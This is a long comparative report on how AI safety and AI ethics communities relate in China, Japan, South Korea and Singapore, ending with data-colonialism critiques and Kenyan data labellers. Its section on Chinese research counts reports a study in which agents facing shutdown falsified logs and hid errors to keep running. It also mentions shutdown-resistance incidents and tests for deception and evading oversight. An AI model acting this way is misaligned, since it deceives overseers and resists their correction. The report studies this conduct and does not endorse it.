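Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on AI modelled on the brain, directs both a research centre on AI ethics and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Few Americans have run an ethics centre and a safety institute at the same time. The Beijing institute is a city-level counterpart to the national AI safety institutes and seems to test Chinese models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Zeng's work abroad. In 2023 he warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction, and he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the same danger.

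Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing who advises the State Council, chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 lunli norms, including their clause on keeping AI under human control. Zeng sits on the same committee. In a 2024 *Science* article led by Yoshua Bengio, Xue and his co-authors warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". He also signed two of the first three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings at which Chinese and Western experts have warned of threats to human existence.

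Andrew Yao fits the safety camp more clearly. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and helps convene the dialogues. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and that if they did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues mention no work of his on discrimination or labour.

Singer and colleagues chose all three men because they helped build a safety organisation, so their careers are not a fair sample of Chinese researchers. Xue's ethics work also consisted of rules for developers, as lunli usually does. A career like his combines two branches of Chinese policy, which is easier than combining Timnit Gebru's work with Nick Bostrom's.

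### The institutions around the safety association

They helped to build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, though its founders call it China's version of an AI safety institute. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and it did not test models itself. In its name, "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

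The members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, a state think tank under the industry ministry. CCID, another member under that ministry, mostly promotes industry. Singer and colleagues suspect it was included to represent development interests.

Shanghai AI Lab is a government-backed research institution whose main purpose, according to Elmgren and Guest (2024) in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, is to support the Chinese AI industry. But it has also built tests of whether models will help with weapons, cyberattacks or psychological manipulation. CAICT also tests models, and it works closely with the industry alliance that collected Chinese companies' 2024 safety pledge.

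Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety and brings researchers together, has ties to all of these. Early in 2026 it ran a workshop in Munich with two Tsinghua institutes, one of them Xue's. The speakers at its Shanghai forum that summer included Xue, Bengio and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Alondra Nelson, an American sociologist who oversaw the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also attended. A Concordia manager co-wrote a paper on the safety features of AI agents for the 2026 FAccT conference, the ethics camp's main venue. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a delegation briefed OpenAI staff in October.

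### Safety standards and ethics review

Formally, different parts of the Chinese state handle anquan and lunli. The CAC guides TC260's anquan standards, while the science ministry oversaw the 2021 ethics norms. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued the 2026 measures on ethics review.

TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, in March 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the chair is Zhou Bowen, a laboratory director, and the four vice-chairs come from state technical and security bodies: CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. None of the five comes from a philosophy department, a trade union or a women's organisation. Concordia later joined the group as an ordinary member.

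Zhou asked the group at its first meeting to anticipate frontier risks. The standards committee's priorities for 2026 were closer to everyday use. They included agents, protecting personal information, and the safety of chatbots that act like people.

The ethics side overlaps with this group through CAICT. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the think tank plans to help write the standards for ethics review, including how committees should assess risks and what skills reviewers need. It may also open a centre to conduct ethics reviews for other institutions. The industry ministry, on the ethics side, also works on safety. In February 2026 it warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in OpenClaw, an AI agent that was spreading quickly in China.

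| Person or body | Work on anquan | Work on lunli |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Directs Beijing's AI safety institute | Directs an AI ethics centre and sits on the committee behind the 2021 norms |
| Xue Lan | Signed warnings about threats to human existence | Chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms |
| CAICT | Tests models and supplies a vice-chair of WG9 | Plans to help write standards for ethics review |
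| Industry ministry | Warned about OpenClaw and oversees CAICT | Issued the 2026 review measures with nine other bodies |

Zeng also led a 2025 report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge for the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator, the CAC, organises. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report's proposals include emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting models. The conference's official readouts did not mention AI safety, so Zeng's access to the regulator did not bring the subject much political attention.

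Among senior experts, the administrative division mostly separates paperwork rather than people, but it could still separate people lower down. The 2026 measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, and a lawyer or doctor who sits on one in Chengdu may never meet anyone who tests models for deception. Review centres could also turn ethics review into a profession with its own training and meetings. In that case, the rules would create two communities in a field whose senior experts now form one rather small circle.

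### How many safety researchers there are, and what they study

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety and 11 key research groups. The July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026 and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Shanghai AI Lab helped write about one paper in ten. The growth looks real rather than the result of one unusual month, because there were already about 36 papers in June 2025.

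Concordia also keeps a database of more than 700 technical papers by Chinese authors, published between April 2023 and November 2025, or about 22 a month. In 2024 the newer subjects included removing dangerous knowledge from models and testing whether models seek power. By the spring of 2026 many researchers had turned to agents. One team, from a Beijing university and the telephone company China Mobile, gave ten models tasks they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight of the models misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Some agents that faced a shutdown falsified logs and hid their errors to keep running.

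These figures can't show whether safety and ethics researchers are separate, because Concordia collects papers on frontier safety and leaves out ordinary work on fairness. *Whose fairness?*, the count of papers on bias mentioned earlier, found only 60 with authors in China. The two collections differ in method, so a ratio between them would be unreliable, but they suggest that technical safety research in China is considerably larger than research on bias. A useful next step would be to check how many of the researchers who wrote the 700 safety papers have also published on discrimination.

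### Disagreement over loss of control

Chinese experts disagree about how urgent the danger from AI is. In November 2025 CAICT published a report that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave high priority to serious harms that current systems already cause, and medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. It rated loss of control over human-level AI "medium-low" because, although the harm would be extremely severe, it seemed unlikely to happen soon. CAICT still recommended monitoring the risk and preparing for it.

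That differs greatly from Yao's warning that humanity will be eliminated unless it acts, although his university and CAICT belong to the same association. Zhang Yaqin, another Tsinghua professor, holds a view between the two. He expects truly autonomous general intelligence to take 15 to 20 years, but thinks the threat of people using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons has already risen from low to medium.

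The ranking may not last, since CAICT's attention to extreme risks has gone down and up again within two years. Its original 2024 safety benchmark included models' tendency to seek power, but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations, or invented facts, according to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations by the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to the benchmark, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. In September 2026 TC260 listed incidents of resistance to shutdown, which also make "unlikely soon" harder to defend.

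CAICT's reasoning resembles the American ethics camp's, but it kept present and future harms on one list and did not accuse anyone of wasting public money. The dispute over open models did not set ethics against safety either. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicly championed CnAISDA, challenged Bengio's warning that publishing powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that such models might be easier to misuse but argued that openness also makes faults easier to find. She and Bengio were both taking part in the debate about safety, and neither was defending research on discrimination.

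Chinese criticism of safety warnings is harsher when the warnings come from Americans. In September 2026, several American AI leaders called for slower development. China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", Lee reports. Many people in China find predictions of doom remote and distinctly Western, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). This is not a quarrel between Chinese ethics researchers and safety researchers, but it may make Chinese scientists hesitate to repeat warnings that officials have just attributed to foreign rivals.

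### Lawyers, philosophers and critics of working conditions

Legal scholars are more visibly separate from the engineers. Three groups of legal scholars, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University, have each drafted a general AI law for China. They work in law faculties and publish in law journals and the state press. But this separation is by profession, and both professions include people who worry about extreme risks.

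Zhou Hui, who leads the drafting at the Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He also wants the law to stop AI from inappropriately expanding state and corporate power. The Nanjing scholars' draft would ban terrorist uses, large-scale unlawful discrimination and large-scale unlawful surveillance in a single article. It would also grant rights to people affected by AI systems and limit the state's own use of AI. American civil-liberties lawyers would find much of this familiar, although scholars' drafts are not legally binding.

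Philosophers have sometimes written about both subjects too. In 2018 Zhao Tingyang, of the same academy, published an essay on both the "near worries" and the "distant worries" of the AI revolution, which roughly match the American distinction between present and future harm.

Critics of working conditions may be the closest Chinese equivalent to the American ethics camp. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* investigated how delivery companies' algorithms kept shortening riders' deadlines, pushing them to speed and ride against traffic. The companies quickly promised extra minutes. The article drew on the work of Sun Ping, a communication scholar who had studied riders for years. Her subject is far from the work of Zhou Bowen's laboratory, and a co-authorship study might well find little contact between such scholars and researchers who test models for deception. But these critics were objecting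 to the delivery companies, not to safety researchers.

Foreigners probably underestimate these critics because of which Chinese texts get translated into English. When Ding let his readers choose what he should translate next, they voted overwhelmingly for the CAICT report over "The People who Resist AI", the article he had hoped would win.

### Shared concern or limits on advocacy

The lack of a public quarrel has two plausible explanations. Chinese experts may see discrimination and loss of control as parts of one problem. Or the state may restrict independent advocacy so tightly that nobody can start a quarrel, whatever they think in private.

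Funding conditions in China support the second explanation. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Donors gave Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but EconoTimes notes that nobody has worked out how much of this reached AI safety. A foreign charity must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner's bank account. Since 2023, the charity law has stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. An independent ethics institute like DAIR, or a safety institute like the Center for AI Safety, would therefore be hard to fund in China.

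Most of the jobs are in universities, state laboratories and companies. Businesses need government approval to launch an AI product, and ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a market of firms that help them get it. In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced that its research team Seed would set up an alignment department, the first at a leading Chinese laboratory, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). People in such jobs, like the staff of Europe's technology assessment offices, have little need to win over donors, and they would have more to lose from a public quarrel.

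The press matters too, because the Anglophone quarrel took place in open letters and interviews. In *tianyu fang*, a jasmi.news interview about Chinese media, the speaker blames government restrictions for ending the bold investigative journalism that papers such as *Southern Weekly* used to publish. The *Renwu* article shows that an exposé of companies could still attract public attention in 2020.

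Concordia's work is the best evidence against a general ban on awkward findings. Its public monitor compares the capability and safety of 47 advanced models, and the Chinese ones generally score lower on safety than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Concordia publishes this in Chinese and English "without apparent difficulty", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. State media also printed articles opposing a general AI law while the legal scholars were campaigning for one, so people can disagree in public about AI policy, at least within limits.

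Those limits probably restrict the ethics camp's subjects more than the safety camp's. A finding that a Chinese model can be tricked into writing malware embarrasses a company and may help a ministry that wants tighter rules. Research on surveillance or discrimination soon becomes research on the state. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, cites an Australian report that China uses language models for minority languages to deepen its surveillance of ethnic minorities. A researcher in Beijing who published that finding would run a much greater risk than one who showed that a model deceives its testers. The limits may therefore have kept some people from forming a Chinese ethics camp that might have quarrelled with the safety camp.

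Limits on speech explain Zeng's and Xue's careers less well, because a ban on public disputes cannot make an ethicist sign a statement about extinction. Ambition might, since warnings about catastrophe have helped Chinese experts get into international meetings, and Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mainly to get a place in them. Yao, however, gave his warning in China, to an audience from an industry that the government wants to grow. Shared concern is therefore the better explanation for the small group at the top. For everyone else, the lack of a public dispute is poor evidence that the two sides agree. Interviews with Chinese researchers who have moved abroad would probably reveal more than anything published in Beijing.

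## AI safety and AI ethics in Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Limits on speech may help explain why Chinese researchers do not quarrel in public about safety and ethics. That explanation is much weaker for Japan and South Korea, where newspapers and advocacy groups openly attack government policy. South Koreans have argued fiercely about AI, but mostly over whether the government has favoured industry at the public's expense. Singapore's government tolerates less dissent, and it has brought people from both camps together to write a shared research agenda.

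### Japan's principles, safety institute and law

Japan's government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. The seven principles cover human-centred use, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and, as a single principle, fairness, accountability and transparency. Most of them fit the concerns of the Anglophone ethics camp, and none is about machines escaping human control.

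A panel convened by Japan's communications ministry had already raised the issue of control in July 2017, when it proposed guidelines for AI developers that listed "controllability" as a separate principle beside safety, security, privacy and ethics. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published its own ethical guidelines the same year. Under the last article, AI itself would have to follow the same rules as human members before it could join the society.

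Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 within a government technology agency. The institute's September 2024 evaluation guide defines AI safety as a state that includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Its ten headings for testers include toxic output, fairness and inclusion, robustness, and high-risk or unintended use. Loss of control is not one of the headings, though an American reader might have expected a safety institute to include it and leave out fairness.

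Japan's parliament passed its AI law on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June, according to an official outline on Japanese Law Translation, a government website. The stated aim is to make Japan the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI. Japanese Law Translation's full English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), does not contain the words "safety" or "ethics". One paragraph covers the risk that people could use AI for the wrong purposes or in the wrong way, with crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples. National security appears as a reason to develop AI.

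Japan's AI law requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice. Businesses must cooperate with government measures but face no penalty if they don't. If a bank's software unfairly refused loans to women, officials could investigate and advise the bank to change it. They could do about the same if a laboratory trained a model that hid its abilities from testers. The law treats the two camps' concerns equally because it makes hardly anything compulsory in either area, whereas in the EU and China the rules on different risks have unequal legal force.

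### Anzen and anshin

Japanese officials often promise *anzen* (安全, safety) and *anshin* (安心, peace of mind) together. *Anzen* is written with the same characters as the Chinese *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. In 2004 an advisory panel to the science ministry defined *anzen* as an objective judgement that there is no harm to people or property, and said that *anshin* depends largely on each person's own judgement.

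Something can be safe without giving people anshin, or peace of mind. When Tokyo planned to move its fish market to a former gasworks site in Toyosu, experts judged that the contaminated groundwater posed no danger to the market above. The governor still delayed the move, partly because shoppers and traders lacked anshin. Patients could similarly lack anshin about hospital software that makes fewer mistakes than doctors.

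The G7 countries' 2023 Hiroshima Process aims at "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Japanese version translates "safe" as *anzen* (安全) and "secure" as *anshin* (安心), which means peace of mind, whereas the English word suggests protection from hackers. This gives officials a reason to take public worry seriously, whether it concerns a leaked medical record or a rogue machine, but it also tempts them to reassure people instead of fixing the system. Japanese has a separate word for ethics, *rinri* (倫理), so the pairing of *anzen* and *anshin* can't be what keeps separate ethics and safety camps from forming. Japan's AI Safety Institute avoided choosing between *anzen* and *anshin* in its own name by writing the English word "safety" in Japanese characters.

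### Alignment researchers in Japan

Japan's alignment community is small and new. The Tokyo company Araya and the London start-up Conjecture held a conference on alignment in March 2023, and researchers founded a non-profit, the AI Alignment Network, later that year. Tokyo hosted another conference, on technical AI safety, in 2024.

Some of these researchers had been talking to scholars in other fields for years. Koichi Takahashi of the research institute RIKEN, who later helped lead the network, had started a study group on AI and society with the economist Tomohiro Inoue in 2014, covering the humanities, economics, law and politics. Arisa Ema, who studies the social effects of technology at the University of Tokyo, sat on the AI society's ethics committee with computer scientists and on the council behind the 2019 principles. A few people crossed between fields, but there is no Japanese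 version of Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study to show how common that was.

In a 2018 bestseller, the Japanese mathematician Noriko Arai argued that the singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake people, was not coming. She was more worried that many schoolchildren read too poorly to do the jobs AI would leave them. This resembles the ethics camp's complaint that talk of future dangers distracts from present ones, but Arai was arguing more with AI enthusiasts than with people trying to make AI safe.

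### The Iruda affair

South Korea's formative AI scandal came two years before ChatGPT's success drew the attention of regulators elsewhere. In December 2020 the start-up Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It attracted about 750,000 users in roughly three weeks. Some sexually harassed the character and swapped tips for doing so, and others published its abusive replies about lesbians, black people and disabled people. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot in January 2021.

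Scatter Lab had trained its chatbot Iruda on about 9.4 billion private messages from some 600,000 people. The messages came from its app Science of Love, where users uploaded conversations with their partners so that the software could estimate how much the partner liked them. Iruda sometimes produced what looked like real names and addresses. In April 2021 the privacy regulator imposed penalties of 103.3 million won. Users had accepted a privacy policy that mentioned developing new services, but the regulator found that this was not proper consent to training a chatbot. Their partners had often not consented to any use of their messages.

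Either Anglophone camp could have treated the case as its own, because a company had released a system whose behaviour it could not predict or control, and had built it by taking personal data. Korean digital-rights groups took the case to the National Human Rights Commission as a rights issue, and some of them later campaigned over the country's AI law.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act's stated purpose, in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), is both to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness. Legislators modelled it mainly on the EU's AI Act, but they prohibited no uses of AI and set a maximum fine of 30 million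 won, or about 20,000 dollars.

They gave high-impact uses and the largest models separate duties.

| | High-impact uses | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Listed areas such as hiring, loans, school assessment, drinking water and nuclear facilities | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also use the latest technology and could broadly affect life, safety or rights |
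| Main duties | Plan for managing risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight, keep records | Find, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, respond to safety accidents, report to the science ministry |
| Articles | 33 to 35 | 32 |

The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both sets of rules. In the table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the duty to ensure the safety of the largest models is in a chapter called "Ensuring AI ethics and trustworthiness". Korean has separate words for safety, *anjeon* (안전), and ethics, *yulli* (윤리), so the legislators did not have to combine them.

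The threshold is ten times the EU's, so the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would fall well below it. Park (2026) writes in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that no Korean model reached 10²⁶ when the Act took effect, but that a few American models probably did.

South Korea's rules on high-impact uses became much weaker after the Act was passed. Suppose a developer sells hiring software to a shipyard, which uses it to reject a welder. Under the EU law, both companies have duties to protect the welder. The Korean ministry's guidelines treat the shipyard as a "user" for the developer to protect, and most of the duties don't extend to the welder. The exception is an assessment of the software's effect on fundamental rights, which companies need only "endeavor" to carry out. The guidelines also count hiring software as high-impact only if it is fully automated,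 so the rules may not apply if a manager approves each rejection.

Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, blames the ministry's history as a telecoms regulator, used to protecting a telephone company's customers. He has also been involved in the policymaking himself. In 2021 he advised the ministry against copying the EU, and he chaired a subcommittee whose draft became the prototype for the government's plan to amend the Act. His hiring example is still persuasive because it follows from the definitions in the ministry's guidelines.

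The ministry will also generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency.

### What Korean civil-society groups objected to

Byoung-il Oh, president of the digital-rights group Jinbonet, set out the main objections to the Act in writing for APC, an international network of such groups. He said that it banned nothing, gave people affected by AI no rights or remedies, and exempted systems used for defence or national security. He rejected the argument that regulation could wait, noting that public bodies and companies were already using recruitment software and that the police had reportedly finished testing cameras meant to track people and predict crimes.

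In December 2025, the National Human Rights Commission asked the ministry to change its draft decree, and 15 Korean civil society organisations backed the commission in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*. They included trade unions, lawyers, consumer groups and Jinbonet's successor, the Digital Justice Network. They wanted protection for job applicants, patients and borrowers, and they wanted the ministry to treat emotion recognition in workplaces and schools as high-impact. In the same list, they asked the ministry to lower the threshold for the largest models to 10²⁵ operations, but it kept the threshold at 10²⁶.

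These Korean rights groups demanded protection from biased hiring and a lower computing threshold, which Anglophone readers would associate with the safety camp. This is good evidence that the groups did not see that camp as a rival, but weaker evidence that they share its fears, because their statement does not mention engineered viruses or machines that resist shutdown. They may simply have wanted the rule to apply to someone, since they objected that no system in Korea reached the ministry's threshold.

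Chang Yeo-kyeong, director of the Institute for Digital Rights, traces her movement to 1990, when a soldier revealed that the military kept files about civilians on floppy disks. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* (2026), she argues that AI policy should be social policy as well as industrial policy. For example, the government plans to distribute care robots to households so that old people can delay moving into nursing facilities, but the health ministry had little input on whether the robots would improve their care. When workers at Hyundai raised concerns about humanoid robots in factories, the president criticised their union. In Kim's *The Rights of the "Affected Person"* (2026), Chang says the law's biggest fault is that it exempts hospitals and businesses that use AI.

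Korea's closest equivalent to the argument over present and future harm is between these groups and the ministry. Officials said that few systems other than highly automated cars currently counted as high-impact, so the rules were mainly for future risks. Oh and Chang answer that the harm has already begun. An American ethics researcher might say the same to a safety researcher, but the Korean officials were defending a narrow rule, and nobody was asking them to spend more on preventing extinction.

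### What the three safety institutes test

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024. Its director, Kim Myuhng-joo, promised in the Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director* that it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency". He has worked in security and digital ethics for more than 30 years, according to Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership*, so he comes partly from the ethics side.

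Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* gives examples of risks that are those of the safety camp: models that help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that deceive people, evade oversight or copy themselves. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release, and that its tests covered the ability to carry out cyberattacks. No Korean law gives the institute access to models before release. It has published results for Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao. In Yoo's *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (2025), Kim said that institutes around the world were moving from theoretical threats to malicious use.

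Singapore designated a centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in 2024. Late that year, the government's media and technology regulator ran an AI safety challenge with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, in which people from nine Asian countries searched language models for cultural stereotypes. The challenge was labelled as safety but tested for bias, the ethics camp's oldest subject. In the 2026 challenge, participants from 14 countries looked for leaks of private data in English and regional languages (Singapore AISI, 2026). Singapore and South Korea have also jointly tested whether AI agents can do routine office work without leaking data.

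| Institute | Main tests or guidance | Relation to the two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Guides for testing toxic output, fairness, privacy, security and robustness | Mostly ethics topics and ordinary engineering |
| South Korea | Released models, including cyberattack abilities; plans cover weapons and evasion of oversight | Mostly safety topics |
| Singapore | Stereotypes, data leaks and agents, often in Asian languages | Both, with an emphasis on products already in use |

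The word "safety" in an institute's name is therefore a poor guide to its work. When South Korea's ministry needed guidelines for the AI Basic Act, it assigned the rules on the largest models to the safety institute and the rules on fundamental-rights assessments to an institute for information policy. This was one ministry dividing work by topic.

### The Singapore Consensus

In May 2026 Singapore held its second international meeting on AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the result. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was a third lead writer, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Each draft went to all participants for comment, and the final text covers points on which the writers broadly agreed.

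There are four chapters, on risk assessment, development, control and the resilience of society. The chapter on risk assessment has five sections:

1. evaluations of systems
2. the safety of the organisations that run them
3. downstream impact on society
4. loss of control
5. secure facilities for outside testers

The current edition of the Singapore Consensus lists downstream impact immediately before loss of control, without ranking either above the other. The 2025 edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, listed them second and seventh in the same chapter.

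The section on downstream impact covers subjects including deepfakes, labour, inequality, privacy and mental health. Casper and Mindermann call this work greatly under-emphasised and want it to consider the 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI. They recommend field tests that start small and expand, as drug trials do. Nobody can run a trial of a full loss of control, so for that risk they recommend measuring component abilities, such as whether an AI system can copy itself or resist shutdown.

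The two sections are largely independent and overlap only on gradual loss of control, in which AI systems slowly gain influence over the economy, culture and government. To detect this, researchers would need the evidence about jobs, institutions and everyday use that the section on downstream impact calls for, because testing a model in a laboratory would not reveal it.

The agenda still leans towards the safety camp. The steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, and the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI helped run the secretariat. A summary for policymakers lists seven areas, from cyberattacks to users' mental health, and none is discrimination or surveillance. One reason is that the agenda covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, which leaves out policy and much of the specialised software that ranks job applicants or scores loans.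 People in either camp would want to prevent the present harms it does include, such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots implicated in suicides.

Even so, the contributors were more mixed than at most American meetings. They included Dan Hendrycks, who organised the 2023 statement on extinction, and Rumman Chowdhury, who founded Humane Intelligence and used to lead Twitter's machine learning ethics team. Kim came from the Korean institute, and the Japanese one sent Yuma Kurihara.

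### Why there is little rivalry

Cooperation best explains Singapore's case, though the government arranged it and chose the participants. The government also had a commercial motive. Casper and Mindermann describe doubts about reliability and security as a barrier to the adoption of AI agents, so a small trading country has reason to want every kind of doubt addressed at once. Participants also had reason to avoid open conflict because they were guests of a government.

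In Japan, the small size of the alignment community has probably done more than cooperation to prevent a split between the camps. The community has only a few dozen researchers, who need senior academics to take them seriously and have little to gain from attacking the ethicists on government councils. They also control too little money for the ethicists to resent them. Cooperation has helped, but it could come under strain if the alignment community grew much larger.

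South Korea has a large and combative rights movement, so small numbers explain the lack of conflict between the camps only on the safety side. The country's most prominent safety body is a government institute, whose staff test models and don't campaign. The rights groups' opponent is instead the science ministry, which drafted the AI law, wrote its guidelines and, according to Chang, in practice runs the presidential committee on AI strategy. The government had previously called this committee the "National AI Committee", and IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* interprets the new name as a shift from oversight to economic growth. MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026) reported that 17 civil-society groups complained in January 2026 that the draft national plan promoted AI while neglecting its risks.

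Pursuing industrial growth is not enough to prevent a rivalry, because American governments have pursued it too and the American camps still quarrelled. In South Korea, this policy is combined with control by one ministry, which gives everyone who wants stricter rules the same target. Critics are also unlikely to attack each other in statements addressed to a ministry, and may well be harsher on Korean and Japanese social media. An independent Korean group that campaigned for funding to prevent loss of control over AI would be a better test, since the rights groups would have to decide whether it was an ally or a competitor.

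## Data colonialism and decolonial AI as criticisms of both camps

Some writers on colonialism and technology criticise both the ethics camp and the safety camp. The leading institutions of both camps are in countries that profit from AI, and these writers argue that both camps pay too little attention to the people elsewhere who supply the data, labour and minerals. They often call this relationship colonial, though they don't all mean the same thing by the word.

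### Colonialism, coloniality, data colonialism and decolonial AI

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) describes colonialism as seizing territory, exploiting its environment and its people's labour, and directly controlling its society. British rule in Kenya, which ended in 1963, had all of these features.

Coloniality means the power relations that outlast colonial rule. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who coined the term, looked for them in government, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. For example, Kenyan universities still teach in English, though Britain can no longer require it. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o wanted to end English's privileged place in teaching.

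In *Data colonialism* (2018), Couldry and Mejias argue that companies now appropriate daily life as data, much as European powers once appropriated land and labour. Their thesis covers everyone whose life companies record, so it applies to a nurse in London with a fitness tracker as well as to a farmer in Kenya. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they complain that people who talk of "surveillance capitalism" blame a few rogue companies, when collecting data has become normal in warehouses, offices and transport. They also reject proposals to pay people for their data, because payment would make collecting it seem legitimate.

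Decolonial AI is a plan for changing AI research, and someone could support it without believing that Facebook is a colonial power. Mohamed and Isaac, then at DeepMind in London, proposed it with Png, then at Oxford. They want researchers to question the assumptions behind their technical work, learn from the people they usually instruct, and build political communities that include both the people who make AI and the people who live with it.

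### The argument in three premises

The case against both camps depends on three premises:

1. AI companies take data, labour and minerals from some countries, mainly for the benefit of others.
2. The leading institutions of both camps are in the countries that benefit.
3. Where people work shapes what they count as harm.

If all three are true, both camps define harm from the standpoint of the countries that benefit. No author puts the argument in exactly this form, but Mohamed and colleagues come close. They object that the Asilomar principles of 2017 dealt with autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence without recognising that people in the conflict zones of poorer countries feel such threats first. They also think fairness research needs colonial history, because such research tends to treat each biased system as a separate fault.

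*Towards a more comprehensive AI ethics*, a brief by Timcke and Schültken that the think tank Research ICT Africa summarises, makes a similar criticism of the ethics camp's usual topics. Discussions in the "Global North" concentrate on privacy, biased data and opaque systems. Timcke and Schültken think the main question for the "Global South", a contested name for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and most of Asia and Oceania, is how AI will affect existing inequalities of power, both within and between countries.

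### Kenyan data labellers

The best-known case comes from Nairobi. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME, Perrigo (2023) described how OpenAI had outsourced part of the work of making ChatGPT less abusive. Workers read and labelled passages about violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, which OpenAI then used to train a detector to recognise similar text.

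The contractor was Sama, a self-described "ethical AI" company based in San Francisco with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. The labellers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023), a summary of the investigation. OpenAI confirmed that Kenyans had helped build the tool. TIME noted that OpenAI was reportedly discussing a $29 billion valuation with investors at the time.

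For an eight-hour day, those rates come to about $11 to $16. Many Kenyan labellers earn less, and Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the workforce often makes just a few dollars a day. He interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who used to annotate pornography for eight hours and then start a second job, secretly writing the messages of AI "companions" for lonely strangers. "It got to a point where my body couldn't function," Asia said. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements.

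Three people examining OpenAI's detector would notice different things.

| Examination | Main question | What it could find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics audit | Does the detector treat groups of users fairly, and where did its data come from? | It blocks harmless slang used by black or gay people, or nobody recorded who did the labelling | Why the work went to Nairobi |
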